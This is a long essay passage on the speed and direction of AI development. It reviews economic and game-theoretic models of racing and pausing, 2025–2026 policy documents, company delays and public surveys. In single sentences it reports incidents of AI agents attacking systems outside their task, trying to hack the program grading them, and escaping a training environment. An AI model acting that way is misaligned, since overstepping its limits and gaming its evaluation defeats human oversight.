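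| Change | End date fixed | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens one year earlier | +9 | −1 |
| Progress runs 1% faster from now on | +4.5 | −5.4 |
| Every year is 1% better | +5.5 | +5.5 |

An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity at a fixed date. A nuclear war, or a weapon that people are bound to use soon after they invent it, would come sooner if progress came sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress. He points out that advancing it could be justified even if the end date probably isn't fixed. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress breaks even at a 10 percent chance that the date is fixed, because a 10 percent chance of gaining 9 balances a 90 percent chance of losing 1.

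Some dangers depend on how long people remain vulnerable, such as by having no defense against asteroids. Faster progress shortens that period. Other dangers come from crossing a threshold, such as building a new weapon, and reaching it sooner doesn't reduce them. Ord thinks natural dangers are too small to make much difference, since the fossil record suggests they have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a century.

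In the example, a year's head start with a fixed end date is worth more than a 1 percent improvement, but only because the future is short. If the same rise from 1 to 10 takes 1,000 years, the head start is still worth 9, while the 1 percent improvement is worth 55. The comparison is a little unfair to speed, because a lasting improvement is hard to achieve. If the next generation would have passed a reform anyway, passing it now adds thirty years of benefit rather than a thousand. But a year's head start is also hard to achieve, and Ord thinks it might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

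The example assumes that value can be added up, that a year in the distant future matters as much as this one, and that all kinds of progress move together. Someone who cares less about later years could still favor speed even when it shortens the future, because the good years come sooner. Ord describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" and finds it troubling.

The assumption that everything moves together is the least realistic, and dropping it leads back to differential technological development. The example also does not support slowing down in general. A delay has the opposite effect of a head start, so with a fixed end date, delaying everything by a year causes a loss of about 9.

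### Whose years count?

Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about speed and survival in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around our own means the loss of at least a hundred trillion potential human lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can influence last for years or decades. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

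This argument works for people who think that creating a happy life is as good as saving one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drops that assumption and asks what would be best for people already alive, most of whom will be dead within decades. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal heart condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If they launch superintelligence and it goes well, it cures aging, and they face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

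(1 − risk of disaster) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent, but that figure depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. A bet that raises average life expectancy is also not necessarily a good one. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he then builds models that account for such caution.

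People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different starting risks, before any adjustment for caution or impatience.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
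| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If a starting risk of 20 percent falls by a tenth each year, a year's wait lowers it to 18 percent and raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. But about one person in forty dies during that year, and 97.5 percent of 82 percent is about 80 percent, so people alive today gain nothing by waiting. With a starting risk of 50 percent, a year's wait raises the chance of success to 55 percent, and people alive today are better off even after counting the deaths. The longest waits come when research is slow but still makes useful progress, because very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary and waiting for very slow research achieves little.

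Making the model more realistic changes the waiting times less than one might expect. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years, and if people also value extra years less the more they already have, it rises to 8.4. In that last version, launching at the best time still carries about a one in five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's own 2003 argument implies that this risk is far too high for someone who also cares about people not yet born.

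Bostrom also supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause just before releasing it, usually for a few months or years. This depends on people being able to stop at that point. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as that people might pause too early and be unwilling to pause again, or that work might move to the military or to less careful countries. He says the models don't by themselves justify any particular policy.

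One of his variations, helpful to those who care about direction, assumes that medicine reduces death rates before anyone launches superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems. Fewer people would then die during the wait. In one scenario with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18. With a starting risk of 20 percent, it stays at 1.3 years, partly because the model still discounts the future. The urgency in the surgery comparison therefore depends partly on what else people develop, and a society that used AI to treat heart disease and cancer first could be more patient about everything else.

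### A limit that moves

Bostrom's models have one decision-maker who wants what is best for people. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company whose interests differ from society's. In each period the company decides how far to expand a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it can't undo an expansion. The company gets more than its share of the benefit if the technology is good, or bears less than its share of the harm if it is bad. It also knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does.

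People learn about the technology by expanding its use, which reveals effects that appear only at scale, and by waiting, which reveals effects that take time to appear. Expansion is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. Earlier economic models included only one of these kinds of learning. The combination matters because some side effects appear only after many people have used something for a long time.

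The regulator could tax the company, cap the technology's final size or use a more complicated scheme. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand by each date. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would then choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows so far. It allows more expansion after good news and may allow none after bad news.

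Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better worst case than this adaptive limit. The worst case covers anything the company might secretly know and any difference between its interests and society's within the bounds just described. Their second theorem is about a regulator that can't commit to a policy in advance. If the technology can have only a finite number of sizes, the adaptive limit is the only policy with an equally good worst case that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

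A one-step example shows why a simple cap works so well. Suppose that if an AI system is expanded, society would gain 10 if the system is good and lose 10 if it is bad, while the company would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should want the expansion if the system is more than 50 percent likely to be good, but the company wants it if the chance is above 17 percent. The cap stops the company from expanding when society wouldn't want it to. If the company chooses to hold back, it must have learned something that put the chance below 17 percent. Society would then want it to hold back too, so the regulator doesn't need to find out what the company learned.

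Like the deliberation claim, the case for waiting in this model depends on whether more time would change decisions. Waiting is worthwhile when useful information will arrive and people can still act on it. The model also supports a different kind of pause from a fixed-length one, such as the six months requested in the 2023 open letter. Koh and Sanguanmoo call that letter premature in hindsight because, by the time of their paper, people had learned a great deal from larger systems without serious harm. Bostrom reaches a related result when he adds safety tests to his model, since the best plan is then a rule for responding to the tests rather than a launch date.

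The policy that provides this guarantee makes a company wait if it knows its system is good but can't prove it, so another policy might do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that expansion can't be reversed at all, though the Lancaster Amish moved telephones out of their houses. If people can easily undo an expansion, they can learn more by trying it. A more serious limitation for AI is that the model has only one company and one regulator. A government that limits its own companies may be unable to stop another country's companies from going faster.

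### Knowing where the rival stands

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of rivalry as a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

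Suppose two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Skill ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Both will choose a care level of 0.5, which gives each a 25 percent chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its care to 0.4, it wins about 60 percent of the time, but its chance of winning safely falls to 24 percent. Raising its care to 0.6 also reduces that chance to 24 percent. Neither team has a reason to change, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

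Surprisingly, better information tends to increase the danger. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two such hostile teams, calculated from the model's equilibria, which are the combinations of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

| Range of skill | Nobody knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
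| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When skill matters a lot and nobody knows who is ahead, cutting corners gains a team very little, so both teams are as careful as possible. Once they know their positions, a close race becomes dangerous. The team slightly behind could win by taking no care, so the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A leader who is far ahead can be completely careful, but it would have been just as careful without knowing the other team's skill, so the information doesn't make any race safer.

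This doesn't mean that governments should keep AI companies from learning about their rivals' progress. The teams in the model can't make agreements, but real rivals who want one need information to check that the others are keeping it. News that a rival is far behind can also remove the reason to hurry, as it did for Joseph Rotblat in 1944. But AI companies that test each other's products every few weeks are much closer to the case in the right-hand column than to the one in the left, and their leads are often short.

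How much each team wants to win matters even more. If the two teams thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as their own, then with skill from 0 to 1 and no information, both would take full care and the risk of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero. A team that cares more about safe AI existing than about owning it has little reason to race a careful rival. With five hostile teams instead of two, and still no information, each would take only 0.2 care, making a disaster 80 percent likely.

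### Is racing really the best reply?

Supporters of a race between countries often have a simpler model in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from this model and changes the payoffs in three steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the mirror image.

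| Assumption | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race because haste increases many dangers, including misuse, preventive war and loss of control over AI. Even if researchers could make AI do what people intend, a country afraid of losing might still attack. Haste also weakens the research meant to make racing safe. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior are also of little use if a country won't stop when a system fails them.

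They lower the payoff for winning because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A rival one generation behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leading system or sabotage the computers that run it. Finally, they raise the payoff for when neither country races, arguing that agreements would let both avoid these dangers and make other gains, such as shared safety research.

In the last row, let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back gets 5 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 5p. A country that races gets 3 with probability p and otherwise 1, so its expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when 5p is greater than 1 + 2p, that is, when p is above one third. Each side will therefore hold back if it trusts the other enough, but if both are already racing, neither gains by stopping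 alone. This situation is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but can each be sure of a hare alone.

The argument depends on that final step more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once winning is worth only 3. But with those payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Holding back becomes attractive because the payoff when both sides hold back rises from 3 to 5. That increase assumes that cooperation is possible and valuable, which is much of what people who favor racing deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, so one third is not an estimate of how much trust two real countries would need.

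Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more persuasive when they argue that one country's choice affects the other's. If American officials race because they expect China to race, Chinese officials may take that as proof that they must race too. In the table, p is a fact about the rival, but a government can partly change it by accepting inspections or visibly holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

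Even the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't support the strong form of the lost-control claim, that nobody can choose. With the payoffs in the first row, an agreement that imposed a penalty of 2.5 on any country that raced would lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 1.5, and for racing against a racing rival from 2 to −0.5. Holding back would be better in both cases, with payoffs of 3 and 0. The American steamboat law of 1852 solved a similar problem by binding every owner at once. Countries have no legislature above them to do this, so they would have to create both the penalty and a way to detect cheating.

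The countries in the table race because the others do, just as job applicants send a hundred letters because everyone else does, and neither group has mistaken a means for an end.

### Where the values come from

In all these models, the author decides in advance what is valuable. In the 100-year example, the value per year rises from 1 to 10 by assumption. A critic who thinks better tools have left life no better would draw a flat line, and a year's head start would then be worth nothing if the end date is fixed. Someone who thinks life is getting worse would draw a falling line and want a delay. Both could accept all of Ord's algebra. Ord says his framework also leaves out parts of morality that aren't about amounts of value, such as personal freedoms and rules that nobody may break.

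Bostrom's models represent much of the critics' question as a single number, how good a year of life after superintelligence would be compared with a year now. If it would be half as good, perhaps because people had nothing left that they needed to do, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model falls only from 97 to 94 percent. The drop is small because the model compares 1,400 years of life with the 40 people already expect. But if a year of that life were worth only a thirty-fifth as much as a year now, the 1,400 years would be worth no more than the 40, and no risk would be acceptable. Medicine can help estimate how long people would live, but not how much a long life without useful work would be worth.

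The payoffs in a race raise the same difficulty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the prize for winning from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, but they don't ask what the winner would want to do with that dominance. A government that doesn't know what it would want to do with it has no good way to decide whether winning is worth 4, 3 or less than an ordinary peace with its rival.

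Koh and Sanguanmoo do let people learn, but only whether a technology turns out good or bad by a fixed standard. They leave it to democratic debate to settle where the limits should be and who should decide. People often revise their standards as they use a technology, and may disagree even after all the facts are known. By the time the first children with AI companions grow up, researchers may know how many friends they have and how often they feel lonely. Parents may still disagree about whether a companion's constant availability is a benefit or a loss. A regulator would have to choose between these views before it could calculate a speed limit.

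## The AI race since 2023 in documents, interviews and polls

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have published many documents about how fast they want AI to develop. These documents help show whether the race has crowded out the question of what AI is for. That would be the case if they stated no purpose for AI, or stated one that had no effect on their proposals.

### From dominance to prohibition

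In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race." The plan called for fewer regulations and faster permits for data centers, and it named American dominance as the goal. It treated dominance as a means to further ends, arguing that the country with the largest AI sector would set global standards and gain economic and military advantages.

The paper also promised that AI would complement people's work instead of replacing it. To achieve this, it mainly proposed retraining and research into AI's effects on jobs. A company that pays less tax on a machine than on a worker would still have the same reason to replace the worker, so the promise had little influence on the policy.

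A month later China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The goals were higher productivity and an "intelligent society." As a measure of progress, adoption has the same weakness as the coal output Henry Adams used, because a hospital that installs an agent nobody needs still counts toward the 90 percent.

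In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in." The second condition is unusual because it would let people refuse even a safe superintelligence. But the signatories didn't specify how to measure buy-in or whether a majority of Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else.

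### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The comparison repeats the deliberation claim. In the novel, though, Treebeard's people debate for about three days and still have enough time to destroy the enemy's fortress.

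The following month, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for a way to slow down. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories at launch, which later rose to 1,171. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories want the option of buying time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Their stated goal is "a dramatically better future," but they don't say what would be better about it.

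Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the lost-control claim, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, argued that society needs time to understand how large numbers of people use AI together. Laura Weidinger of Google came closest to the question of purpose. She wrote that people should be intentional about how they introduce AI, and that a "mindless race" without assurances that it serves the public interest prevents this. Signatories chose to sign, so their comments can't show what a typical employee thinks.

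### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is more specific about goals. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do, but he still wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

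He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He says studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models offer much more to study. He describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thinks that with an extra year or two, researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

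This is a good answer about safety. It also fits Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, in which waiting is worthwhile if useful information will arrive. Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. But none of his three steps creates a place for the public to do so. The steps are outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

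His comparison with bacteria also doesn't apply to deliberation. People in 2023 could already discuss which jobs they wanted to keep. That year Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The rules they favored overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and later added one principle from it, on disability rights, to the rules for its products. The exercise didn't require a pause in AI development, but nobody had a duty to act on the result.

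The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would provide the place to deliberate that is now missing. But an assembly independent of governments would lack the power to make companies obey it, which only governments have.

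*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He writes that people must ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and that they need to "steer in the right direction" as well as slow down. His examples of "how" are safeguards, careful training and a willingness to hold a model back. A critic of technology's direction would also ask which uses of AI deserve the effort.

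In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. His main point is that the risks may be too large for good management to handle. But a benefit that is only asserted is also hard to use as a guide to what to build. If the main reason to build AI is to find cures, for example, a company could ask whether that requires a more capable general model or just more computing time for medical research.

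### Limits on intelligence

On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control, and they see this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

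Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. It scores how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

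A limit on perplexity would apply equally to a model for designing cancer drugs and a model for writing advertisements. It restricts the means and lets users choose the ends. Hayek would probably have approved of that, and "empowerment" is likewise useful for almost any purpose. But the phrase "people remain in control" doesn't specify which people. It would still be true if a few executives had perfectly obedient AI systems and most of humanity had no more say than before.

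The White House had already responded to Amodei's first essay. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), though Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

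| Document | Pace it wants | End it names | Who is to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | As fast as possible | American dominance, prosperity and security | Companies, under fewer rules |
| China's AI Plus plan, August 2025 | 90% adoption by 2030 | Productivity and an "intelligent society" | The central government |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence for now | Safety, freedom and dignity | Scientists and the public |
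| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | An option to slow down | A "dramatically better future" | Governments, through an international effort |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower, without halting | Cures, growth and democracy | Companies first, then governments |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Press ahead | Safety | Companies and their boards |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Slower, with limits on AI that builds AI | Medicine, science and less poverty | Legislators |
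| OpenAI, November 2026 | Keep building, within limits that rise | Human empowerment and control | AI companies together, and "society" |

The writers all name a purpose for AI, but Amodei and OpenAI could swap purposes without changing their proposals. This is partly because AI has so many uses, and people who want very different things from it can agree on a safe pace. But someone still has to discuss those purposes elsewhere, and only the October 2025 statement would let the public's wishes stop anything.

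### Should the builders set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. Karpf argues that all three steps of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, who would have desks at Anthropic and examine the same models as its employees. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees did, they would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from the company's own investors. He compares this arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

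Government inspectors have a similar pay problem, since bank examiners also earn less than bankers. But as Karpf says, the government can punish a bank that ignores its examiners. Amodei has since moved some way toward Karpf's position by asking for legislation. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than Congress does, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. This doesn't fully answer Karpf, who thinks the industry shouldn't shape its own regulations at all. But Karpf's remedy requires a government that wants to regulate, and the White House has said it would prefer not to.

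The objection also matters for the direction of technology, although Karpf doesn't emphasize this. He writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money." A company that sets its own pace will presumably find it easier to delay research that brings in little revenue than to delay a product customers want.

### Haste and delay inside the companies

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

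The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is true if efficiency means the number of tests per day, but automation speeds up the search for known problems more than it helps people think of new ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

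That same month OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policy is an example of what the lost-control claim describes. OpenAI's staff knew what the tests were for, so the policy doesn't suggest that they had mistaken speed for a goal in itself.

Two companies voluntarily slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its closed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost," Constantin reports. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that this moved the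 start from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its rivals, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. If a company trained such a model every 90 days and needed each one to build the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, an increase of about 16 percent. If an advance took only 24 hours, as Samuel Hammond expects once AI does all the work, the wait would lengthen the cycle from one day to 15. The rule causes little delay now and would matter most if AI research became very fast, which is also when a company would be most tempted to drop it.

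These delays count against the strong form of the lost-control claim. They also suggest that a stated goal can still guide a company, since both companies gave up speed for safety. But the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and Anthropic had a financial reason to delay, because a stolen model would have cost it a great deal of money. Doubt about whether a product was worth having was not the reason for either delay.

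### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 executives argued openly about what AI development is for. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show AI drives more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same argument, refusing to hand over decisions becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone.

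Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

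Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he said that efficiency and security are never good enough reasons to give up "legitimacy or self-determination." He opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

Once AI decides better than people do, they have a reason to keep governing themselves, even when they choose badly, only if they value self-government for its own sake. Amodei does, at least when it comes to government. By Mills's account, he expects people to want to keep many decisions for themselves even where AI would decide better. He also compared the question to autocracy, which he argued faster decisions wouldn't justify. Ellul expected nearly the opposite from a society ruled by efficiency.

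Amodei's line between tasks and government is hard to draw. Deciding one application for housing benefit is a task, but a system that decides all of them does much of the work of a welfare ministry. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. That would be close to governing, since elections are largely about who gets what.

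Amodei complained that his rivals repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products." The criticism is fair, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that automate more and more work, but it applies to Anthropic too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that the company said Claude had written more than 90 percent of its codebase in September.

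The historian Yuval Noah Harari described how people could lose control without ever agreeing to give it up. Castro reports that Harari told an audience his biggest fear is that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore." Each decision to let AI run part of finance or science could be sensible, and people might still be unable to judge the whole. Langdon Winner's idea of drift describes the same danger.

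The dispute is good evidence that the race hasn't completely stopped people from asking what the technology is for. But it took place in posts and interviews, a week after Anthropic sold shares to the public, and no product or law depended on its outcome.

### What the 2023 signatories wanted

People's views may differ from the documents they sign. In 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked the first hundred signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity's existence. Many didn't expect a six-month pause to happen, or to achieve much if it did. A large number were mainly concerned about how fast Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were competing, and signed to draw attention to that.

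These signatories were therefore closer to the critics of acceleration than the letter's most alarming passages suggest. But those who replied may differ from those who didn't, and the first hundred included many prominent academics, who had less to lose from a pause than company employees did.

### Playing out the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-play exercise in which players lead governments and AI companies through several years of imagined progress. Players can negotiate, unlike the pairs in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues summarized what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years.

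Races between teams tended to make the imagined world less stable. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Weak computer security could let one team steal another's lead, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game completely.

This supports the weaker form of the lost-control claim, that competition makes choosing much harder. But the summary relies on the facilitators' judgment, and the designers built the possibility of catastrophe into the rules. Players also hold their roles only for an afternoon, so they can learn how hard it is to keep an agreement, but the exercise can't show whether a real chief executive gradually forgets why the company exists.

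### What researchers and the public want

Surveys ask larger groups directly, and the wording of the questions matters a great deal. The table paraphrases the questions closely.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers in the full survey | What rate of AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity's future? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
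| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, develop quickly 9% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | How much of a role, if any, should AI play in each of these activities? | Developing medicines: about two thirds want some role. Advising people about their faith: 73% want none |
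| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and under what conditions? | Not until proven safe, or never: 64% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | US adults | Would you support or oppose a data center in your community? | Oppose 57% |

The researchers were divided, with slightly more wanting faster progress than slower. They answered in 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so they may think differently now. The American public seems much more cautious, but Gallup's question makes caution easy to choose because it pairs slower development with safety and data security and leaves out anything people would lose by waiting. The result would probably be closer if the question said that slower development would delay a cancer treatment. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a ban when it commissioned its poll, so the poll's wording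 deserves a careful reading.

Gallup and AI Impacts asked only about speed and the conditions for it. The Future of Life Institute also allowed "never" as an answer, but that answer combines people who fear superhuman AI with people who simply don't want it. Pew asked about purpose, or at least about use. Most Americans accepted AI in weather forecasting and the search for new medicines, but about two thirds rejected any role for it in judging whether two people could fall in love. They plainly have opinions about direction that a question about speed can't measure.

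Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Most of the pacing proposals of 2026 would do little to prevent that, since even a perfectly safe AI could weaken both.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Castro cites, found that 77 percent of Americans worried that data centers would raise the cost of electricity. The poll doesn't address the speed or purpose of AI development, and someone could oppose a data center over electricity costs while using a chatbot every day. But a planning hearing about a data center is one of the few occasions when residents get to vote or object before a company builds something for AI. They can't use the hearing to say what the computers should be used for, such as which diseases to work on first.
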